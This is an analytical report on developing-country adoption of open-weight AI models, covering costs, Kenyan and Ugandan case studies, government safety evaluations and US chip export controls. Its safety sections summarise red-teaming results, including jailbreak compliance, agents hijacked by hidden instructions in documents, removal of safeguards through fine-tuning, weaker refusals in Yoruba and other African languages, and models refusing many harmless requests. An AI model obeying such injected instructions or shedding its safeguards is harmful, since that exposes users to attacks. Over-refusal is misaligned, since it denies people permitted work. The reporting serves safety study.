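In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models*, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, reports that 30 percent of those choosing open models gave lower cost as their main reason and 28 percent gave privacy. If all of the roughly 1,180 users of open models answered, the gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. If each could name only one main reason, most chose open models mainly for something other than cost.

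The reasons reported vary with the question asked. Mozilla reports that buyers prioritise licence terms (31 percent) and ownership (26 percent). Mozilla has an interest in that result, since it has long promoted open-source software and its announcement urges readers to be "owners, not renters". In McKinsey's January 2025 survey, *Open source technology in the age of AI*, users of open models were mostly satisfied, chiefly because of performance and ease of use. At that time, the most common open models in large companies were Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

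Open models are harder to put into service. Of the developers who used them, 51 percent ran them in a finished product, compared with 63 percent for closed models. The gap was small at businesses with 2 to 50 employees (53 percent for open models and 54 percent for closed ones) and much larger at those with more than 1,000 (57 and 73 percent). A six-person firm in Nairobi may therefore be at little disadvantage with an open model, unless small firms in Kenya differ from those elsewhere. Developers who used open models had trouble with deployment, maintenance and infrastructure, much of which a hosting company takes over, but they seldom complained about how well the models performed.

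There is much less evidence from developing countries. Hermansen and Gerosa (2025), in *The Value of AI for Africa, the Middle East, and Türkiye*, reviewed existing studies for Meta, which publishes Llama. They used data about AI in general where they found none about open models. In one survey they cite, only 9 percent of respondents came from outside the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. They also cite the accounting firm KPMG's finding that 92 percent of Nigerians use AI, whereas Microsoft estimates that 9.3 percent of working-age people in Nigeria and its neighbours do. A survey that reached mainly educated people online could produce a figure as high as KPMG's.

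Techsoma, an African technology news site, cites a 2023 survey in which 82 percent of 120 African start-ups depended on foreign APIs for at least one core function. More than half said they did so mainly because local alternatives were unavailable or unreliable. But APIs can also provide services such as payments or maps, and few capable open-weight models were available in 2023. Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, asks developers every year whether they use AI tools, but that question doesn't cover why they chose them. Our World in Data warns that the sample isn't random, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, plans a study of AI on local devices in Africa, South Asia and Latin America, according to its *Looking beyond the cloud*.

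None of these surveys covers both price and model choice among developers in a developing region, though smaller regional surveys may. The most informative question would be whether a developer who uses an open-weight model would switch to a closed one if it cost the same.

### JibuDocs and the million-dollar comparison

JibuDocs is a Kenyan tool that turns paper legal records into a searchable database, much like the imaginary Nairobi firm's product. One of its founders, Sentai Simons, used about 1 million legal files to tailor a Chinese open-weight model and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). Simons says using Claude would have cost more than $1 million, and calls this "the difference between having a business and not having a business". Zhang's *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐*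 (2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that draws on an August 2026 New York Times report, gives the same figures.

One million dollars spread over 1 million files is $1 per file. Anthropic's most capable public model that summer, Fable 5, cost roughly $10 per million tokens, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). At that price, $1 pays for reading 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 English words. The table shows what different Claude models would cost to read the whole archive once at list input prices.

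| Average length of a file | Fable 5 ($10 per million) | Opus 5 ($5) | Haiku 4.5 ($1) | Haiku 5.5 ($0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | $100,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 35,000 tokens | $350,000 | $175,000 | $35,000 | $3,500 |
| 100,000 tokens | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

Writing a 1,000-token summary of every file with Fable 5 would add $50,000. The middle row is based on Zhang's statement that the finished system takes up about 140 gigabytes. If that is the text of the files, each one averages 140 kilobytes, or around 35,000 tokens, and Fable 5 would have to read them all about three times for the cost to reach $1 million. If the 140 gigabytes are the model's weights or scanned images, the figure is little help in estimating how long the files are.

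Simons's claim can therefore be true, but only if the model is expensive and the files are either very long or read repeatedly. Customers' searches could cause some of that repeated reading, since the model may have to read several documents to answer each one. Still, few buyers use Claude this way. Fortune reports that Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. A small Claude model could have read the archive for about what Simons spent, or for much less at Haiku 5.5's price, though perhaps with more mistakes.

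Price per token also may not explain the whole 40-fold difference. Osawa reports in *China's Open-Source Models Challenge Anthropic in AI Coding* that the Chinese company MiniMax launched its M2 model at 8 percent of the price of Claude Sonnet. At that ratio, $1 million of work with Claude would cost $80,000 with M2. Simons would have needed an even cheaper model or less work to get down to $25,000. The two totals may also cover different things, since one includes development and the other may cover only tokens.

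Simons's emphasis was different when he spoke to Xinhua in September. He said DeepSeek and Qwen, the models his team uses, were a very good starting point, but it mattered more that a company could keep training them on its own data. A price cut on Claude wouldn't be enough to win over a business that depends on being able to do that.

### Sunflower

The non-profit Sunbird AI published its methods and test scores for Sunflower, the Ugandan language model based on Qwen 3, so outsiders can see what modifying a model achieved. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sunbird gathered books, news and more than 500 hours of talk radio in Ugandan languages, much of it unavailable online. Sunbird trained Qwen to predict this text, then to follow about 3,000 example instructions, and finally to prefer good answers over bad ones. The last step made the model less likely to invent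 facts or repeat the same words endlessly.

The first and main training stage for the larger, 32-billion-weight version took about 8 hours on eight GPUs, which would cost $192 if each GPU rented for $3 an hour. Failed experiments, data collection and translators must have cost far more. Grants from the Hewlett Foundation and Canada's IDRC supported the work.

Akera and colleagues tested translation in 31 languages with chrF, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one, letter by letter. Averaged over both directions, Qwen 3 scored 0.192 before the extra training that turned it into Sunflower and 0.400 after it. Sunflower scored 0.435 when translating into English, ahead of the closed models Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.408) and GPT-4o (0.354). But on general knowledge questions in three African languages, GPT-4o answered 65 percent correctly and Sunflower 42 percent.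 So in 2025 a Ugandan translation service had good reason to choose Sunflower even if the closed models had been free, but a service answering factual questions did not.

It is less clear why Sunbird chose Qwen over other open-weight models. Xinhua reported in October that Ernest Mwebaze, who led the project, found Qwen better at Ugandan languages, cheaper and easier to customise. The published scores give mixed support. Before any extra training, Google's Gemma 3 beat Qwen 3 on one translation measure, chrF, by 0.227 to 0.192, but Qwen led on another. On the knowledge questions, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights scored 38 percent, compared with 28 percent for Qwen 3 with 32 billion. Mwebaze may have seen a difference after training, when performance matters more. "Cheaper" can't refer to a fee for the weights, because Gemma and Llama are also free to download.

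Sunbird used Gemma for newer work. Munga explains that Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can handle speech, which helps people who can't read well. Sunbird still used Qwen too, and by August 2026 it was offering Sunflower models based on both Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The model developer's nationality seems to have mattered little, and both models have open weights.

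Open weights don't come with the training data, although Munga writes that they do. Chinese developers withhold it, as The Wire China points out. Sunbird can therefore train Qwen further but can't check the data Qwen was originally trained on.

Some of it seems to have carried over to Sunflower. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked the model political questions in Luganda, three times each. Sunflower called China a democracy with Chinese characteristics and avoided criticism of its human rights record. It also defended the high pay of Ugandan members of parliament, while Alibaba's own Qwen models mentioned the public anger about it. Sunbird's further training may have caused the difference on pay, whether or not anyone intended it. Uganda's government is a partner in the project.

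### Different models for different jobs

Many firms use more than one model. Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims and looks for fraud, uses GLM models from China's Zhipu AI alongside Western ones. It found that the Chinese models gave comparable results at lower cost for high-volume work such as data extraction, classification and customer support. The only source for this is Xinhua's October report, which includes no prices or error rates. Still, using cheaper models for high-volume work makes economic sense when each task earns little.

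Alteredverse, a start-up in wealthy Singapore, also uses different AI tools for different tasks. Its engineers prefer Anthropic's Claude Code for writing software, but use Qwen to play characters in virtual worlds because they find it gives the characters more personality than Meta's open models do. The company estimates that using Alibaba's cloud servers cut its costs by 70 to 80 percent. Some of what firms save with Chinese AI may therefore come from cheaper servers rather than cheaper models.

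Christian Guntur Lebang of Lab45, a think tank in Jakarta, told The Wire China that Indonesian developers consider Claude better but "will always pick the cheapest one". Lebang also estimates that less than 10 percent of Indonesian technology companies use AI at all. But Damar Juniarto, who has worked with students at ten Indonesian universities, found that they relied mainly on ChatGPT and that none used Qwen or DeepSeek daily. ChatGPT has a free plan, so students don't face the prices that developers do.

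For some firms, Chinese open-weight models are also the most capable they can get. Tze Jin Shee of Entermind AI, a Malaysian consultancy, wants the largest model available and finds nothing comparable from Western developers. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion weights, while Google's Gemma 4 has 31 billion. A firm like this might pay more for an American open-weight model if a large enough one existed.

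### National projects

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has adapted models from Alibaba, Google and Meta to the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia. It chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama for its latest regional model, according to AI-Radar's *The "Open-Weight" Strategy Challenging Silicio Valley*. It may not stay with Qwen, since it has worked with all three developers. Its SEA-LION models matter to poorer neighbours because they cover languages such as Indonesian, Burmese and Khmer.

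Malaysia has not clearly committed to using DeepSeek, despite headlines suggesting that it has. In May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would adopt Huawei's chips and use DeepSeek as its "sovereign" language model. Two days later the trade ministry said the government had neither reviewed nor endorsed the project. AI-Radar still cites the announcement as an example of countries embracing Chinese models. Malaysia's 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as the main companies involved in AI infrastructure and training, and no Chinese ones.

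Diplomacy may partly explain this. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, thinks a formal agreement with Alibaba or Huawei would draw unwelcome attention from the United States. Private companies have more freedom to work with Chinese firms. Malaysia's Zetrix worked with DeepSeek to build NurAI, a chatbot based on Islamic law, and hopes to sell the chatbot to government agencies.

### Which reasons recur

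Price is the reason developers mention most. Simons, Mwebaze and Curacel all give it, as does Michael Michie of EverseTech, who told Xinhua that most of his clients choose Chinese models. Developers who run a model themselves must also pay for hardware, which is scarce. Hermansen and Gerosa cite a figure from Zindi, an African data science platform, that only 1 percent of data scientists have access to GPUs.

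The second reason is the freedom to modify the model. Mbugua Njihia, a Kenyan technology expert, told Xinhua that developers can adapt open-weight models to local languages and industries with fairly small datasets. The research that Chinese companies publish also helps. Shikoh Gitau, who heads the Kenyan firm Qhala, says DeepSeek's papers made her team reconsider how much computing power a capable model needs.

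I would put control third, over both data and the system itself, although researchers and executives stress it more than small firms do.

Lawrence Nderu of Jomo Kenyatta University says in China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa* (2026) that local hosting protects sensitive data and reduces dependence on outsiders. Zhang's newspaper reports that some African developers compare using an American model to renting a house and using a Chinese one to owning a home. But future models may not be available on the same terms, since Alibaba has closed its latest Qwen models and MiniMax now wants a share of especially profitable uses. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* similarly argues that relying on open models leaves African developers dependent on the companies and countries that produce them.

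Local-language quality ranks lower because the direct evidence comes mainly from Sunflower, where Sunbird's own training produced most of the improvement. Support comes up only occasionally. A former senior adviser at Amazon Web Services said that developers faced long reviews before joining some American companies' programmes and could get help more easily from Chinese companies. Support could still matter a good deal, since Shrivastava reports that AI projects reach production 67 percent of the time with an established vendor's support and 33 percent of the time when organisations build everything themselves.

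None of these developers mentions ease of payment, even though payment problems keep some people from using chat apps. Developers who couldn't pay for an API may never have built a product that a journalist would write about.

The same bias affects the whole ranking. About half of the developers who use open models worldwide haven't put them into production, but the case reports feature the ones who have. Firms that are content with GPT or Claude don't fit in an article about the rise of Chinese AI. The cases also overlap. Simons and Mwebaze appear in both Xinhua's and Zhang's articles, and Njaaga's *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* (2026) repeated China Daily's story in a Kenyan newspaper six days later.

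Xinhua and China Daily belong to the Chinese state, which wants other countries to adopt Chinese models. Michie's company works on local GPU infrastructure, so it benefits when clients run models in Kenya. Critics have leanings too: Alex Colville, who wrote both the analysis of Sunflower's answers and The Wire China's report, works for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. But his report for The Wire China supports the claim that price matters to developers in Indonesia, so that claim is more credible than if it came from Xinhua alone.

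Developers who modify open-weight models also take over some of the work of making them safe. The start-up Cliniva adds its own guardrails to the open models it builds on, according to ImpactAlpha's *From apps to infrastructure, African startups are building AI for Africa*. Sunbird asked volunteers who speak Ugandan languages to test Sunflower for safety and bias, then trained it further on the problems they reported.

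## What safety tests show about the cheap models

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines depends on the safeguards built into the model. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested how well these safeguards work in some of the most capable open-weight models. They also test what the models can do, because a model that is bad at hacking can do little damage that way even if it complies with every request to hack.

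### How far open-weight models trail

CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. It assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

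p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

and looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should have a 93 percent chance at a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

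In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro only about two months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its report, whereas CAISI chose its benchmarks before testing and included two that aren't public. In one of these, models rewrite software in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. V4 Pro may therefore do less well on unfamiliar work than DeepSeek's results suggest.

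Even so, V4 Pro was good value. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more. In September 2025, by contrast, CAISI had found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less on average.

Open-weight models lag less in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. It also had them attack simulated company networks. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

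GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the network, so it lagged by four to seven months. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Across all subjects, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

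Low prices help attackers as well as start-ups. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' prices that July. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. But V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best models when it came out, and extra attempts don't help if a model can't complete a step at all.

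In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer than GLM-5.2 to completing a simulated attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models succeeded in six or seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network has no defenders or alarms and was deliberately built with a way in, so success there is evidence about attacks on small, badly protected companies.

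Kimi K3 did worse on a test of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models managed it for 20 flaws on average.

Moonshot's next model closed much of that distance. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported similar results for the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither completed the institute's hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and Anthropic has stronger models, so the institute concludes that the gap with the strongest models has broadly held, while the models anyone can download have become better at hacking.

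| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | All subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | UK AISI |
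| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on three newer networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months | UK AISI |

Each lag depends on which closed models were available for comparison, so differences of a month or two mean little.

These comparisons measure ability, but the public can't use all of a closed model's ability. In the joint tests of Kimi K3, the institutes switched off the American models' service-side safeguards to measure their full ability. CAISI did the same when it measured the abilities of GLM-5.2's rivals. The versions on sale have filters that might block much of the tested work. Someone planning an attack may therefore gain more from an open-weight release than the lag suggests, since the closed model that reached the same level months earlier might not have helped.

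### What the models refuse

In 2025, users could easily get harmful answers from DeepSeek's models. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested software agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. At the Nairobi firm, a contract that a client uploads could contain a hidden instruction of this kind.

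The announcement of these results was partly political. In it, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation made clear "that American AI dominates". But CAISI reported much better results for a Chinese model the following year, which makes its tests harder to dismiss as advocacy.

That model was GLM-5.2. CAISI gave it 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the 31 published hijacking attacks worked. When CAISI used software to search for new hijacking attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models.

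GLM-5.2 was much less likely to refuse when the harmful purpose was not obvious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack in up to 300 steps, and it never refused. People who repair software do similar work, so it is hard to tell from the task alone who is asking. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing attacks or breaking into the simulated network. V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but too inconsistently to hinder the British tests.

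In these refusal tests, CAISI left the closed models' filters on and ran the open-weight models without any. Those are the conditions the public would find in a closed service and a firm would find if it ran the weights on its own hardware. Because the filters differed, we can't tell from the results how much of the gap between the closed and open-weight models comes from training. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own APIs, or other hosts, where added filters could make the same models safer.

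### Safeguards after the download

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. CAISI therefore describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse a model. Some developers let customers train closed models further, which can also weaken the safeguards, but the developer controls the training service and can withdraw it.

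People who lack the skill to alter a model may still be able to use one that someone else has altered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It adds that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so protective measures can at most make this burdensome.

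Size limits who can run the most capable of these models privately. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, so it needs more than four times as much memory as DeepSeek's R1. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Almost anyone can run small models, but these are less capable. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards makes more difference in larger models, because larger models have a greater ability to cause harm for the safeguards to restrain.

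Accidental damage may be a more immediate problem for a firm adapting a model to its own work. Casper and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both report that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. Training changes the weights that produce refusals, and land records or radio transcripts contain few examples of declining a request. The Nairobi firm could train Qwen on Kenyan land law, test only its summaries, and never notice that the model now refuses less.

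Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again after any significant change to its training. A firm can also mix examples of good refusals into its own training data. Neither step requires the developer's help, but someone has to know about the problem and pay for the work.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, while filtering the training data can keep the model from acquiring it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. The missing material was also hard to add through later training. One filtering method used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

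How well filtering works depends on the subject and how it is done. It seems to work best when it removes a whole technical field. It has done little to prevent toxic language, and one attempt had no useful effect on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Filtering out hacking knowledge is especially awkward because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it or that it finds through a search tool.

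Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, then compared the model with a version trained without those cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while the uncut version solved 90.5 percent. The original Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model still performed as well as Mythos 5 in the British tests.

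The timing of the cuts may partly explain their limited effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with extensive additional training. If so, Moonshot could leave hacking material out of the additional training but not out of K3's earlier training. The most durable results Casper and colleagues describe come from filtering data at the start of training, when a model acquires most of its knowledge. Doing that for K3.1 Pro would have required training a new model from scratch.

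One developer's restraint also does little if a rival doesn't do the same. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, one of the cheapest open-weight models, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too limited could switch to a cheaper model without losing anything. But Moonshot measured and published what the cuts achieved, so other developers can judge whether to copy them.

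Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, until it had finished its safety tests. It let selected security companies test the model before it widened access and opened the API. Tse and colleagues use this as an example in their framework, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. The framework sorts planned releases into three zones. A developer may publish a "green" model's weights, should restrict or delay a "yellow" release, and should suspend a "red" one. Under the framework, the same level of ability counts as more dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

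The framework is voluntary, and developers place a model in a zone by overall judgment rather than a fixed score. A company whose reputation comes from open releases has an interest in rating its own models green. The framework is still a change from a year earlier, when CAISI's 94 percent figure was the best-known fact about the safety of Chinese models.

### Safeguards in less-used languages

A user in Lagos or Addis Ababa may get less protection than these tests suggest, even from a closed model, because developers do most of their safety training and testing in English. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), native speakers judged how six models answered 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. More than half of the requests were new and were about Nigerian issues, such as false claims about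 elections or insults against ethnic groups.

Most of the models were easier to misuse in the Nigerian languages than in English. The largest difference was 23 percentage points, for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini in Yoruba. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most consistent across languages. Both are closed, and the other four models have open weights, so being closed did not guarantee equal protection across languages. All six are well behind the models on sale in late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

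Some models looked safe in Yoruba because they didn't understand the question. Aya 101, which Cohere trained on 101 languages, understood only 28 percent of the Yoruba requests. A garbled answer about making a weapon does no harm, but the same model can't help with a question about malaria either. This accidental protection will disappear as models get better at Yoruba, unless they also learn to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba.

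*TukaBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with jailbreaks. Models were more likely to give either a harmful or an incoherent answer in languages with less training data, and they refused most reliably in Swahili, one of the better-supported African languages. They also often refused close to half of the harmless requests, in English as well as in African languages. A word that sounds dangerous may be enough to make a model refuse an innocent request. For a legal tool that has to summarise criminal cases, these unnecessary refusals could cause more trouble than missed ones.

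Service-side filters have trouble with these languages too. Many are small AI models, called guardrail models, that label messages as safe or unsafe. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrail models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu, with about 2,000 requests in each. Half of the requests were harmful, and the other half were harmless requests about the same local situations. Nearly half of the models scored 53.1 percent or less on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a filter catches with how often its labels are right. Tossing a coin would score about 50 percent.

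A host or small firm that adds an ordinary guardrail model to DeepSeek or Qwen may therefore get little protection for customers who write in Hausa. General-purpose models, both open and closed, were better at recognising harmful requests, but checking every message with one costs more. Many of the models that recognised these requests best also had large performance gaps between English and the African languages.

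Evidence on South Asian languages is more indirect. Anyanwu and colleagues cite earlier research in which harmful requests succeeded 68 percent of the time in languages with non-Latin scripts and 41 percent of the time in English. Hindi, Bengali and Tamil use non-Latin scripts, but so does Japanese, for which developers have far more training data. The average is therefore only a rough guide to any one of these languages.

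The language of a question can also affect a model's political answers. CAISI found in late 2025 that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so an English-only test would have missed most of the agreement.

Local developers can repair some of these weaknesses. Azime and colleagues trained small guardrail models on their own data, and these rivalled models up to 30 times larger. Training general-purpose models on examples of good answers and refusals also made them substantially safer. The data include roughly 950 training requests in each language, less than a third of the number of instructions Sunbird used for Sunflower. With open weights, a Ugandan or Nigerian team can do this training without waiting for the original developer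 to work on the team's language.

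## What export controls on chips and closed models have done

A Ugandan or Nigerian team that wants to repair a model's safeguards needs chips for training, and the US government restricts who can buy the best ones. For part of June 2026, it also restricted who could use two of Anthropic's closed models. These export controls are meant to keep powerful AI away from rival states, especially China, but they could also change what developing countries pay for AI and which models they can get.

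### Chip limits and the price of Chinese models

The United States has tightened its controls on AI chips since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, and in January 2026 it set conditions for licensing some others. The terms in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of each of these chips to China and Macau at half of those to American customers. By late November, shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200, had stopped.

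A shortage of good chips makes a model more expensive to train and to run. The server in the earlier example costs $7,960 a month and can produce 13 billion tokens, or 61 cents per million. If a Chinese developer has to use a server that costs the same but produces half as many tokens, each million costs $1.22. A model that needs half as much computation per token brings the cost back to 61 cents. Efficient designs such as mixture-of-experts have probably offset part of the added cost in this way, though developers with better chips can use them too.

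Chinese chips offset another part of the controls' effect, more for running models than for training them. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes analysts who say that Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's processors can already handle many inference tasks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro can run on several Huawei systems with open-source software. Tao also quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, who expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that has reason to play down the effect of American controls, so Xiang's admission is more persuasive than the praise for Chinese chips.

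The best sign that chip limits have affected prices is DeepSeek's price increase of August 2026, when the company seemed to be short of computing capacity. Chip limits probably contributed to the shortage, but so did rapid growth in demand, and nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much each contributed. Hosts outside China can still run the same weights on Nvidia chips and charge less, so for the Nairobi firm, chip limits on China matter less for models that are already public than for future ones. The limits might lead Chinese developers to release weaker models, or to keep their best ones closed to recover higher training costs.

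Comparing what Chinese and non-Chinese hosts charge for the same open-weight model before and after each change in the controls would help show whether the controls raise the cost of running models in China. If they do, the price gap between the two groups should widen. Changes in profit margins could hide the effect, since a Chinese host might accept a loss to keep its customers.

Chinese developers have also found ways around the controls, so the low prices of 2025 and early 2026 don't show what a strictly enforced ban would do. Quartz (2026) describes suspicions that Chinese AI companies bought advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that such sales need a licence (BIS, 2026). Other companies rented the chips. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies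 with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The US government also suspects Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule against this kind of renting, and it took effect three days later. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, according to Johnson (2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

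"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already over the limit when the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence.

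The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Singapore is rich, but the other four are middle-income countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, though the seller has to report the sale. The rule also restores older licence requirements for groups of countries that have included Egypt and Pakistan.

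By early December the rule had been in force for about two weeks, so its effects on prices and supply can still only be predicted. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre now has to wait for a licence and may not get one, while Microsoft or Amazon can go ahead. Malaysia could therefore keep gaining computing power but own less of it. Malaysian companies might also buy Huawei chips, which is the opposite of what the US government wants.

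If data centres in Malaysia have to turn away large Chinese customers, rental prices there could fall at first because the centres will have spare machines to rent to others. In the longer run, investors may build fewer data centres there because some of the expected demand was Chinese.

For a firm that buys its own machines, the delay and paperwork act like an import tax. If they add 20 percent to the price of the $240,000 server, its total monthly cost rises from $7,960 to $8,960. The server then has to be busy more than 52 percent of the time, rather than 46 percent, to cost less than a host that charges $1.32 per million tokens. A refused licence would matter far more than this modest increase, especially to a hospital in Indonesia that has to keep its records in the country or a university that wants to train a Thai language model.

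The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on where the model comes from. A Malaysian host can apparently still run downloaded Qwen weights for Malaysian customers, but if DeepSeek rents machines in the same building, its use counts towards the limit. The rule could therefore make it harder for Chinese developers to serve Southeast Asia themselves without affecting local hosts of the same models, provided those hosts can get chips. It would hardly affect a firm in Kenya, which can buy tokens from hosts anywhere.

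Licence records would show how many applications BIS receives from each country, how many it grants and how long its decisions take. To find the effect on price, one could compare the hourly rent for the same Nvidia chip in Malaysia and in a country without the new requirement, such as India, before and after 19 November.

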